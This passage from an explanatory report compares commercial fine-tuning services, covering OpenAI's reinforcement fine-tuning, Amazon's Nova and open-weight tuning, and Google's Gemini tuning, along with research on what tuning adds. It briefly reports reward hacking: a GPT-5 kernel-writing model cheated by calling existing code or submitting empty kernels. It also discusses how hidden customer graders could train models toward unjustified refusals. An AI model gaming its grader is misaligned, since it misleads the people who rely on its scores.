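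SafetyKit's four-point gain is the smallest in the list and the easiest to interpret. The company's software decides whether products and posts break online marketplaces' detailed written policies. In a later account of SafetyKit's work, OpenAI (2025) said RFT had improved both recall, the share of violations the system catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, but gave no figures for either. By then SafetyKit was also using GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, so its overall accuracy of more than 95% can't be credited to RFT.

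OpenAI chose these examples, and it had little reason to include failures. Jesson, in *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, published both good and bad results from three tasks. Jesson's test compared RFT on o4-mini with supervised tuning of GPT-4.1 mini:

- To extract names of people, places and organisations from text, RFT on ten examples cost $65.07 and improved the model. Supervised tuning on all 127 available examples cost $0.41 and gave better results.
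- On programming tasks in a computer terminal, RFT on just two recorded sessions cost $168.57 and clearly improved the model, while supervised tuning made GPT-4.1 mini worse.
- On customer service for a shop, RFT made o4-mini worse, and supervised tuning did better.

The two methods started from different base models, so the test does not isolate the effect of the training method. It still fairly represents the choice customers faced, because OpenAI did not offer both methods on one model. With several thousand decided claims, the insurer would probably do best to try supervised tuning for the sorting first. RFT would be more attractive if the insurer had few reliable decisions, or if applying the policy's clauses took several steps of reasoning.

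### Microsoft's version

Microsoft announced RFT for o4-mini at its developer conference in May 2025 and made it generally available on 10 September. Muralidharan (2025), in *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry*, recommended it for reasoning under complex rules, such as legal analysis and compliance checks, and recommended supervised tuning for output formats and simple classification. At first, customers could train in two regions, one in the United States and one in Sweden. By April 2026 they could train in 13, according to Microsoft (2026).

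Microsoft's graders were much the same as OpenAI's, though it initially allowed fewer models to act as judges. It added the GPT-4.1 family in April 2026 but advised customers to use fixed rules or code where possible. A fixed rule always gives the same answer the same score, so a rising score reflects a change in the model rather than the judge.

Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a spending limit that pauses a job once training and grading have cost $5,000. At OpenAI's rate of $100 an hour, that would pay for 50 hours of training without grading. After the pause, the customer can deploy the latest saved version of the model or resume the job with no further limit. The pause also gives customers a reason to check what the model has learned before they spend more.

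The same documentation lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as a second base model for RFT, but only in private preview, so some Azure customers could not use it. Microsoft (2026) advised customers to try a job on o4-mini first and move to larger models once the grader was working.

### Tool use during training and access to GPT-5

In late 2025 OpenAI introduced Agent RFT, which extended RFT to agents (models that use software tools to complete a task). The model could call the customer's own tools over the internet while it trained. Zi and Hang said OpenAI had never before let its models interact with the outside world during training. Some customers could also start from GPT-5, although OpenAI's general guide still listed only o4-mini as a base model for RFT.

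The five steps of the loop stay the same, but each attempt now includes a series of actions. Before deciding on a motor claim, the insurer's model could look up the policy, search for earlier claims on the same car and request typical repair prices. OpenAI gives each attempt an identification number and attaches it to every tool request and the final answer. The insurer's software can then track everything the model did in one attempt, and the grader can take account of wasted searches as well as the decision.

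The training can also limit the number of requests by cutting off and penalising any attempt that exceeds a set budget. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-style agents had to find the right report among 2,800 financial documents and answer a question from it with at most ten requests. Over about 50 training steps, the average validation score rose from 0.53 to 0.65, while the model used fewer requests and less reasoning. In the medical test the reasoning had grown more than fourfold, so RFT can either lengthen or shorten it.

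Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trained a model to find the files that a programmer would need to edit. According to Zi and Hang, the model improved by about 5 points with 100 examples and about 10 points with 1,000, so more data helped even though reinforcement fine-tuning can learn from very few examples. The model also learned to make several requests at once, which cut the number of rounds of requests from between eight and ten to four.

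Cosine, whose coding assistant had appeared in OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o tuning, gave its agent more than 30 tools and scored it 0 whenever its code failed the tests. This made success rare, so Cosine paid for larger batches to ensure that each contained some working code. If 1% of attempts succeed, a group of four has about a 4% chance of including a success, and a group of 32 has about a 28% chance.

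Mako used GPT-5 to write kernels, small programs that control how a graphics processor carries out a calculation. Mako had only about 100 training prompts. The model soon began to cheat by calling existing code or submitting kernels that did nothing. Mako's staff read its attempts, found seven such tricks and changed the grader to catch them. Zi and Hang said the resulting system beat the previous state of the art by 72%. But the system also wrote three kernels for each task and kept the best, which would have helped an untuned model too.

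Letting a model act during training is risky. If the insurer connected its payment tool, every training attempt could send someone money. Hang said customers sometimes build imitation tools for this reason. These work well enough for teaching a model to format requests correctly, but an imitation of a large archive will rarely return what the real one would, so the model learns less about using the results.

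Agent RFT also let customers run the grader on their own servers, which a developer had asked for in reply to Sharma's announcement in May. OpenAI sends each answer to the customer's server and receives a score. The insurer could score decisions against confidential records, such as which refusals later failed in court, without uploading those records. But OpenAI never receives the grader's code. If the insurer gave every refusal a score of 1, OpenAI could discover the rule only by comparing the answers with their scores or by testing the finished model on valid claims.

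## Amazon's reinforcement fine-tuning of Nova and open-weight models

Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning to Bedrock on 3 December 2025. The training loop is much like OpenAI's, but the grader can be a program that the customer runs, which OpenAI allowed only in Agent RFT. The only base model at launch was Nova 2 Lite, a fast, inexpensive reasoning model whose weights Amazon does not release.

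### Prompts, logs and Lambda functions

A customer can supply at most 20,000 prompts, according to AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning*. The prompts can come from a new file or from Bedrock's logs of the customer's past requests. AWS's launch post, *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning*, presents logs as a way to do without labelled data. But the insurer's logs would contain a model's decisions, not the correct ones. The grader would have to judge each decision without a reference answer or find one elsewhere, for example by using the claim number in the prompt to look up the adjuster's final decision.

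The grader can do such a look-up because it runs in AWS Lambda, which runs a customer's code whenever another system calls it. Bedrock sends the function the prompt, the model's answer and any reference data from the training file, and the function returns a score. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, the function can call outside services and run for up to 15 minutes. OpenAI's ordinary Python graders can run for up to two minutes and have no internet access.

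For tasks without a clear right answer, the customer can instead choose a model on Bedrock as the judge and write its instructions. Bedrock's web console then turns those settings into a Lambda function. A sample grader in AWS's *您的 Amazon 环境中的自定义奖励函数*, a Chinese-language guide to custom reward functions, uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to score Nova's answers. AWS does not list that Claude model as tunable, but customers can still use its scores to train another model.

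Amazon discloses more about the training than OpenAI does. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* names the algorithm as GRPO, the group-relative method from the previous section. Bedrock trains a rank-32 adapter, according to AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock*. In that post's test on a small Qwen model with 1,000 maths problems, a rank-1 adapter came within about 5.5% of the best score from training every weight. Thinking Machines had found no gap at rank 1, but both results suggest that adapter size is not the main constraint on this kind of training.

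Customers who want more control can use SageMaker, AWS's broader platform for training models, to train all of Nova 2 Lite's weights and set the penalty for moving away from the base model. They can also run supervised tuning before RFT, which AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning for Amazon Nova* recommends when the base model never succeeds at the task. The insurer could teach Nova 2 Lite its house style from examples and then train it on scores, a combination OpenAI did not offer for o4-mini. The insurer still could not use its photographs, because Amazon's RFT accepts only text.

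### What Amazon can observe and restrict

A training job identifies the grader only by its Lambda address, and AWS's *LambdaGraderConfig* allows that address to point to the latest version of the code. A customer could therefore change the scoring rule while a job is running. The function could also send each answer to a server outside AWS and return the score it gets back. Although Lambda runs on Amazon's machines, reading the code before training might tell Amazon very little about which answers the function rewards. AWS's guides to reward functions don't describe any such review.

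Amazon can still compare the answers with their scores, as OpenAI can with Agent RFT. If the model writes eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, one pass produces 160,000 scored answers. That would be enough to expose a crude rule, such as a score of 1 for every refusal. A grader that gave lower scores to answers approving payments to one district would be harder to detect, because Amazon would need to know which of the district's claims were valid.

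Even the customer may not notice a faulty rule. AWS's *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026) warns that a slightly wrong reward can teach the wrong behaviour while the training curves look healthy. One of AWS's published sample graders, which checks whether a model has correctly classified the sentiment of a text, shows how easily this can happen. If the answer is not in the expected format, the code searches for "positive", then "negative", then "neutral", and accepts the first word it finds. It would therefore read "not positive but negative" as "positive".

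Amazon also documents fewer checks between training and use than OpenAI does. The five steps in its Bedrock guide go from monitoring training to deploying the model, with no safety test like OpenAI's, which covers 13 categories. Amazon may run such a test without listing it.

AWS describes monitoring after deployment for models that customers build with Nova Forge, a paid programme for deeper customisation, and run on SageMaker. According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, classifiers may scan requests and answers for harmful content, but no human reviews them and SageMaker does not store them. If the system detects a possible violation, AWS can ask the customer to explain how it uses the model, and can suspend access if the customer does not comply. Like OpenAI's monitoring, this system would probably miss an unjustified refusal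 letter.

Amazon also controls who may loosen its content rules. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), companies with approved uses can adjust moderation for the first-generation models Nova Lite and Nova Pro, but they cannot turn off the controls that protect children and privacy. Nova Forge also includes tools for changing a model's safety settings.

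### The 66% and 73% claims

In *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025), AWS claims average accuracy gains of 66% over base models, but does not name the tasks or datasets or give starting scores. AWS later described the figure inconsistently, as "up to 66% on average" in the Bedrock guide and "up to 66%" in the best-practice post. The second wording would make the figure a maximum.

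If 66% is an average of relative gains, it could come mostly from tasks where the base model did badly. Suppose accuracy rose from 10% to 22% on one task and from 75% to 84% on another. The relative gains would be 120% and 12%, which average 66%, even though neither score rose by more than 12 percentage points.

Phil Mui, a senior vice president at Salesforce, gave the figure of up to 73% in a statement Amazon published at launch. He attributed it to AWS's own benchmarking against the base model for Salesforce's "specific business requirements". Neither company described those requirements or published the scores. Mui also said Salesforce expected to use RFT to extend what it had already achieved with supervised tuning. A comparison with the base model does not show how much RFT would add to supervised tuning.

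AWS reports that in one training run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the average reward on the training problems rose from about 0.5 to between 0.8 and 0.9. On held-back problems it levelled off at about 0.88 after some 40 steps, so the model had not simply memorised its training data. Its average answer shrank from about 625 tokens to 400.

AWS does not name the base model for this run. Many current models solve over 90% of GSM8K without tuning, so a starting reward of 0.5 suggests either a very small model or many answers that the grader could not parse. In the second case, part of the gain would come from learning the answer format, which might also have been possible with a better prompt.

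### Open-weight models and tool use

On 17 February 2026 Amazon extended RFT on Bedrock to two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) also describes access to intermediate checkpoints, which lets a customer return to a version saved before the model began to exploit its grader. The customer has to supply a Lambda function for these two models, but the function can call a judge model.

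On 25 March, SageMaker added 12 more open-weight models. They ranged from a 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 to gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion weights. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026), customers could use supervised tuning, DPO and RFT on these models without managing servers. In June, Amazon added supervised tuning and RFT for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano.

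On 3 June 2026 SageMaker also began offering training over many steps of tool use, with a reward that covers the whole sequence, similar to OpenAI's Agent RFT. The service supported Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20b, a 27-billion-weight Qwen model and a 31-billion-weight model from Google's open Gemma family. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026) explains that the customer's agent software can run on any infrastructure, while SageMaker collects a record of each attempt and updates the model's weights.

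Nova Forge had offered a more flexible version since December 2025. AWS's *Reinforcement Learning* describes two private networks, one for training the model and one for the customer's software. The customer's software requests each reply from the model, runs the tools, calculates the reward and sends back the completed attempt. The customer can therefore control nearly everything that happens during an attempt without receiving Nova's weights. This arrangement also allows graders that need more than 15 minutes, such as a chemistry simulation that scores a proposed molecule.

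Companies that specialise in hosting open-weight models divide the work with customers in much the same way. According to Fireworks AI's *Basics*, the customer writes an evaluator that scores answers from 0 to 1 and can connect an agent running on the customer's own server. Training produces a LoRA adapter, as on Bedrock. Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service, gives customers lower-level control. Their own programs direct each training step, so they can choose the loss as well as the reward.

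### Where a host's limits bind

Suppose Amazon refused to train Qwen3 32B on the insurer's descriptions of injuries. The insurer could take the same file and the same base model to another host, or download the weights and train them itself. Let $M_h(b)$ be the tuned versions of base model $b$ that host $h$ permits, and let $M_{\text{own}}(b)$ be those the customer can train on machines it controls. For an open-weight model, the customer's full range is

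$$\bigcup_h M_h(b)\;\cup\;M_{\text{own}}(b)$$

The last set has no data screen or release check unless the customer adds one. For Nova 2 Lite, by contrast, the customer has only $M_{\text{Amazon}}(b)$, so if Amazon caps the number of prompts or excludes images, the customer can't avoid the limit by switching to another host.

A fraudster who wanted a model trained to help stage accidents would have the same choice as the insurer. A host that refuses to train an open-weight model for this purpose can make the training slower or more expensive, but cannot prevent it. The extra cost may be slight for small models. The Llama version of OpenAI's rare-disease demonstration cost about $50 to train. Larger models need more hardware. For example, a sample SageMaker job for Nova 2 Lite uses four machines with eight GPUs each. Many customers would accept a host's limits to avoid running a system of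 that size.

A customer may also be able to do the same task with an open-weight model when a closed one is restricted. If a tuned Qwen3 32B sorts claims as well as a tuned Nova 2 Lite would, the insurer loses little when Amazon restricts Nova. AWS's headline figures compare tuned models only with their own base models, so they don't help the insurer choose between the two.

### The Nova models without RFT

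At launch, AWS said support for additional models was coming soon, but the models it then added came from other developers. In August 2026, Nova 2 Lite was still the only Nova model on Bedrock's RFT list, and customers could train it this way in only one US region. The list did not include Nova 2 Omni, the more capable Nova 2 Pro, the speech model Nova 2 Sonic, or the first-generation Nova Micro, Lite and Pro.

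Customers had been able to use an earlier kind of reinforcement learning, proximal policy optimization (PPO), on those three first-generation models. SageMaker introduced PPO in July 2025, and AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova customization in Amazon SageMaker AI* describes how it takes its scores from a separate reward model. Amazon had offered PPO for Nova Pro, so it evidently could provide reinforcement learning on a larger model than Lite. AWS's announcements give no reason for leaving Nova 2 Pro out of RFT.

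Nova Forge customers got early access to Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni in December 2025. Amazon described this as a head start on building applications and custom models, but named only Nova 2 Lite as a model customers could start customising immediately.

According to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*, subscribers could also start from checkpoints that Amazon had saved during pre-training or mid-training. Such a checkpoint has had less training than the finished model in how to converse and when to refuse. OpenAI had withdrawn this kind of starting point from its own service in 2024. Amazon lets customers mix its curated data into the training, which it says helps preserve the model's general skills and safety benefits.

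## Google's tuning services, from PaLM 2 to Gemini 3.5 Flash

Google opened tuning of PaLM 2, its main language model at the time, in preview on 10 May 2023, a little over three months before OpenAI opened tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Customers used example answers to train text-bison, the PaLM 2 model for general text, on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI models, which Google has since renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud made text-bison tuning generally available on 29 August, a week after OpenAI's launch, and added previews of tuning for its chat model and two coding models the same day.

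### Human feedback on PaLM 2

Google also offered a form of reinforcement tuning on PaLM 2, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The reward model's scores then train the first model. *Google Cloud advances generative AI at I/O* (Yang, 2023) announced the service for selected testers in May 2023. It entered public preview for text-bison on 29 August, fifteen months before OpenAI announced its reinforcement fine-tuning. Google also offered it for Meta's open Llama 2 (Vahdat and Yang, *Vertex AI extends enterprise-ready generative AI development with new models, tooling*).

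The insurer could have used the same kind of data as for OpenAI's preference tuning, pairs of letters with one marked as better. Developers usually train a reward model $r$ on such pairs by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The reward model relies on the same assumption about the manager's choices as DPO. If it scores the preferred letter 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, those scores imply a 69% chance that the manager prefers the first. Once trained, the reward model can also score letters that no manager has read. The language model can therefore write new letters and learn from their scores, whereas DPO calculates its loss only on the two letters in the file.

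Google's RLHF tuning gave customers less control over the score than OpenAI's later service did. An insurer that writes its own grader can give 0 to every letter with the wrong decision. With RLHF, it could only supply judgements and hope that the reward model learned the rule from them. Google was earlier with reinforcement learning on customers' preferences, but OpenAI let customers write their own graders before Google did.

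Google did not announce RLHF for Gemini, the successor to PaLM 2. Its tuning announcements for Gemini 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 cover only supervised tuning. Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform training overview* still lists RLHF but names no model that supports it. An insurer that moved from PaLM 2 to Gemini in 2024 would have had a better base model but apparently no way to train it on its managers' preferences.

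### Gemini 1.0 to 2.5

Most of the dates below come from Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* and, for the Gemini 3 models, its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The release date of Gemini 1.0 Pro comes from an older Google Cloud archive of notes, and the tuning date of Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from Gelman's *Gemini momentum continues with launch of 2.5 Flash-Lite* (2025).

| Model | Model generally available | Supervised tuning |
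|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 (preview) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash | 24 May 2024 | 24 September 2024 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 11 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 June 2025 | 17 June 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 8 August 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22 July 2025 | 8 August 2025 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 October 2026 (preview from 22 June) |
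| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July 2026 | 19 October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 |

Google began letting customers tune Gemini 1.5 Flash and the larger 1.5 Pro on images, audio and documents as well as text, a week before OpenAI opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to images. It added video later. Google first supported function calls in training examples in March 2025, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, seventeen months after OpenAI added them for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

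Google let customers train Gemini 2.5 Pro on example answers from 8 August 2025, 52 days after the model's full release. At the release, Gelman had called it Google's "most capable model" but announced tuning only for 2.5 Flash. Training on example answers seems to be the only tuning method Google offered for 2.5 Pro, because the company announced preference tuning for 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite and later limited reinforcement tuning to two Gemini 3 models.

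By then, customers could tune Gemini only through Google Cloud. Google also sells access through the Gemini API, a simpler service for developers, but tuning there ended in May 2025, when Google deprecated Gemini 1.5 Flash-001. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* said this left the service with no model that supported tuning. It directed developers to Vertex AI and said Google planned to bring the feature back.

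### Limits on the training data

For the Gemini 2.5 models, Google Cloud allows up to 10 million text examples, or 300,000 with other media, in a training file of up to one gigabyte. Most text tasks would reach the file size limit first, because 10 million examples would have only about 100 bytes each, roughly one short sentence. A claim of 1,000 tokens takes about 4,000 bytes, so the insurer could fit about 250,000 claims. A customer whose examples were all the maximum 131,072 tokens long could fit only about 2,000.

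Images don't have to fit within the training file's one-gigabyte limit, because the file can contain their web or storage addresses instead. Google Cloud's *Image tuning* allows up to 30 images per example and 20 megabytes per image, so 300,000 examples could include 9 million images. Microsoft's limits for GPT-4o allowed 3.2 million.

Since May 2026, customers have also been able to set the resolution of each image, video or PDF in an example. The insurer could use the highest setting for a close-up of the dent, where rust might affect the outcome of the claim, and a lower one for a photograph of the street. Higher settings use more tokens, and Google charges for every token in the file once per epoch.

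Customers can tune a model on PDFs without first converting them to plain text. Google Cloud's *Document tuning* suggests turning internal documents into a knowledge base from which sales staff could get product specifications and prices. That is a doubtful use, because tuning on examples is a poor way to teach a model new knowledge, as Harvey found with case law. Prices also change, and replacing a document in a searchable collection is much easier than retraining a model. The insurer would have a better reason to use PDFs if it wanted the model to sort scanned claim forms.

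### What an adapter size restricts

Google trains adapters and lets customers choose from fixed sizes, up to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for 2.5 Pro. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, larger adapters have more trainable weights, so they can learn more complex tasks but need more data and time. The document doesn't define the size numbers, but they are probably the rank $r$ from the first section, because Google Cloud described the adapters in its reinforcement service as LoRA adapters when the service launched.

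In that case, training can change each adapted matrix $W$ only by

$$BA = \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^{\top}$$

where $b_i$ is a column of $B$ and $a_i^{\top}$ is a row of $A$. Each term measures one feature of the input, $a_i^{\top}x$, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $b_i$ to the matrix's output. At size 8, a matrix can therefore gain at most eight such corrections. In a matrix as large as GPT-3's, they would contain about 197,000 numbers, or 0.13% of the 151 million in $W$.

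Adapter size does not limit the strength or the subject of a correction. Doubling every number in both $A$ and $B$ makes the change four times as large without raising the rank. A small adapter could probably learn a simple rule like "Refuse every claim" more easily than the exceptions in a long insurance policy. A cap on adapter size therefore mainly limits how much a model can learn, and gives little protection against a harmful change that is simple to learn.

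The cap may hardly matter for reinforcement tuning, because rank-1 adapters did so well in the tests by Thinking Machines and Amazon. A higher cap can only add possibilities, since any size-8 adapter is also a size-16 adapter with eight of its corrections set to zero. The lower cap on 2.5 Pro doesn't necessarily mean less capacity than on Flash. Google doesn't publish the widths of the models' matrices, but if Pro's are twice as wide, a size-8 adapter on Pro has as many weights per matrix as a size-16 adapter on Flash.

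### Preference tuning for Gemini 2.5

Google returned to tuning on human preferences with Gemini 2.5, this time using DPO, the method OpenAI had introduced for GPT-4o. *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum, announces the feature for 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. The post must be later than OpenAI's December 2024 launch, because Google first released 2.5 Flash in April 2025.

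The file and example limits match those for supervised text tuning, but the data can contain only text, so the insurer would have to describe a photograph in words before asking a manager to choose between two letters about it. Google Cloud counts the prompt twice for billing, presumably because the model processes it with each answer. A 1,000-token claim with two 200-token letters is billed as 2,400 tokens per epoch.

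Google strongly recommends one or two epochs of supervised tuning on the preferred answers, followed by preference tuning from the resulting checkpoint. The first stage makes the preferred answers more likely, and the second increases their probability relative to the rejected ones. OpenAI gives much the same advice. Tuning in this order does not fully prevent the unintended shifts in probability that Razin and colleagues found.

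### Reinforcement tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash

On 15 June 2026, Google opened a preview of what it calls reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it later added the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The service uses the same basic training loop as OpenAI's and Amazon's.

The reward function can be Python code, a model that grades responses, or a program that the customer runs on Cloud Run, Google's service for hosting software. The last option resembles Amazon's use of Lambda, and would let the insurer look up how a claim ended. Since September 2026, customers have also been able to set up tuning jobs on a web page and test a reward function on sample prompts before they pay for training. The insurer could enter a well-written letter with the wrong decision and check that it scores 0. This kind of test can reveal a careless rule, but it can't show which ways of exploiting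 the reward function will emerge after thousands of attempts.

In a sample job in Google Cloud's *Quickstart*, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and goes through the training file 15 times. On 1,000 claims, that would produce 240,000 scored answers. If the sample's batch size of 32 counts prompts, each update uses 512 answers. Google says jobs run for hours to days. It charges by the token for the training phase, whereas OpenAI charged $100 an hour for training o4-mini.

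Customers choose between two thinking levels. MINIMAL keeps the reasoning before an answer short, and HIGH lets the model decide how much to reason. The insurer could use MINIMAL to sort simple claims cheaply, and HIGH to apply several clauses of a policy in turn. Google Cloud describes reinforcement tuning as letting the model try different lines of thought and learn which work best. Its supervised tuning leaves the thinking out, so tuning at HIGH offers training in reasoning that example answers do not.

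The prompts can include images and audio, and for 3.5 Flash also video. Neither OpenAI nor Amazon let the insurer train one model on both photographs and scores. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the insurer can supply the photograph of the rusty dent and the adjuster's decision, even though the adjuster never mentioned the rust. Attempts that take the rust into account should reach the right decision more often, so training would tend to reinforce checking for it.

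OpenAI recommends reinforcement tuning mainly for tasks where a grader can easily check the answer, while Google also suggests it for poetry and other creative writing, possibly with human or expert evaluation in the reward. When nobody can say precisely what makes an answer good, the model may learn whatever the reward function favours, as happened with the o4-mini model that learned to write crowded, unfunny jokes.

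By default, Google deploys the last checkpoint to an endpoint in the customer's project. If the model has begun to exploit the reward function, the last checkpoint is likely to be the worst affected, so customers have good reason to compare it with earlier ones. The sample job saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and customers can test them in Google's web console. Google's overview of the service doesn't describe a safety test before deployment like OpenAI's, which covers 13 categories.

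### Starting from a model that is already tuned

A reinforcement job can start from the base model, from a model tuned on example answers, or from the result of an earlier reinforcement job. Google calls this continuous tuning. In the notation of the first section, supervised tuning followed by reinforcement tuning gives

$$T\big(T(b,\text{SFT},d_1,h_1),\,\text{RFT},\,d_2,h_2\big)$$

so the tuned models from one job become permitted starting points for the next. OpenAI did not allow this combination on o4-mini, though Amazon offered it for Nova 2 Lite through SageMaker.

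The main benefit is that supervised tuning can make success common enough for reinforcement tuning to work. Suppose the insurer's grader gives 1 only if the decision, the clause and the format are all correct, and the base model succeeds in 1% of attempts. A group of 16 answers then has about a 15% chance of containing a success (1 − 0.99¹⁶), and the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. If training on a few hundred old claims raises the success rate to 10%, the chance rises to about 81%, so the same reinforcement budget yields more than five times as many useful groups.

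The two stages can also use different data. The insurer could teach its house style with a small set of carefully written explanations, then train on a much larger archive that records only decisions and clauses. It could also start one reinforcement job from another and change the grader between them, for example by first rewarding correct decisions and later adding points for the explanation.

The second stage may undo some of what the first one taught. If the grader ignores tone, the model may drift away from the house style, since training no longer rewards it. The stages may also conflict because supervised tuning teaches the model to answer without thinking, while a later job at the HIGH level has it think first. Google does not say whether the first stage makes the second less effective. The insurer could find out by running the same reinforcement job on the untuned model and comparing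 the two results on held-back claims.

Google listed this route in its launch documentation, but customers could not use it on 3.5 Flash at first, because supervised tuning of that model entered preview only on 22 June, a week after reinforcement tuning. Every tuned Gemini 3 model costs 1.5 times as much to use as its base model. An insurer that tunes mainly to shorten its prompts therefore saves money only if, at the base price, the shorter requests would cost less than two-thirds as much as the original ones.

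### Supervised tuning of Gemini 3 and the order of additions

Customers waited longer for supervised tuning of the Gemini 3 models than they had for Gemini 2.5. In a thread on Google's forum, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer with tuned copies of 2.5 Pro in production asked for a rough timeline. Google planned to shut down 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2026, and customers could not yet tune any Gemini 3 model. In April, Google Cloud postponed the retirement of the 2.5 models to 16 October.

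Limited tuning of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite began on 20 May. On 19 October, three days after the planned retirement date, Google made supervised tuning generally available for 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. If Google kept to its schedule, customers unwilling to rely on a preview would therefore have had a gap in service. Customers leaving 2.5 Pro also had to move to a smaller type of model, because Google had not opened a newer Pro model to tuning.

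Tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on 20 November, 79 days after the model's release. Google Cloud announced no tuning for 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash, which it had released in July and August. Reinforcement tuning was still in preview.

Google and OpenAI added the main kinds of training in a different order:

| Customers could train on | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | August 2023 (RLHF preview on PaLM 2), after April 2025 (DPO on Gemini 2.5) | December 2024 (DPO on GPT-4o) |
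| Function calls | March 2025 | October 2023 |
| Images | September 2024 | October 2024 |
| Scores from a customer's grader | June 2026 (preview) | December 2024 (research programme), May 2025 (release) |

Google and OpenAI introduced tuning on images a week apart. The widest gap was in tuning for function calls, which OpenAI offered well before Google. OpenAI also publicly released reinforcement tuning, which trains a model using the customer's own grader, thirteen months before Google's preview. However, OpenAI offered its tuning methods on separate models, so customers often had to choose between methods. Google's reinforcement tuning accepted images from the start and let customers build on a model that had already had supervised tuning. Google was also still adding base models in November 2026, when OpenAI had already closed its service to new customers.

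## What experiments show about the effects of supervised and reinforcement tuning

Each new training signal let customers run jobs they could not run before, but it takes experiments to show whether those jobs produce models that customers could not have got another way. The customer results that providers published rarely show this, because most lack a starting score or a comparison with another method.

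Outside researchers have tested closed models by tuning them through the hosted fine-tuning services, under the same limits as other customers. OpenAI's staff have also tuned its models internally, where those limits need not apply. Most careful comparisons of training methods use open-weight models, which researchers can train however they like. These models are usually smaller than the commercial ones, so the results are more reliable for understanding how a method works than for predicting how large its effect would be on GPT-4o or Gemini.

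### New skills or more reliable ones

OpenAI tells customers to use reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) only on tasks that the base model sometimes gets right. Perhaps, then, RFT merely turns lucky successes into routine ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea on open models with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

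$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose the insurer's model gets each of two difficult claims right in 2% of attempts. With 256 attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of getting each one right at least once. Training then raises the success rate on the first claim to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, which makes the model far more useful, but the average chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 99.4% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second claim.

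Yue and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. They used GRPO, the group-relative method that Amazon also uses, and held back 821 problems for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Held-back problems, 1 attempt | Held-back problems, 256 attempts |
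|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, the single-attempt score rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out problems. The score for 256 attempts on the held-out problems fell by more than 4 points. A customer watching only the training reward would have seen steady progress throughout.

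The trained models also solved few problems that were out of reach before. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. By contrast, a related Qwen model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek's much larger R1 solved more problems than its base model, whether it had one attempt or many. These results suggest that supervised tuning can extend a model's abilities further than reinforcement learning when better answers than the model's own are available to train on.

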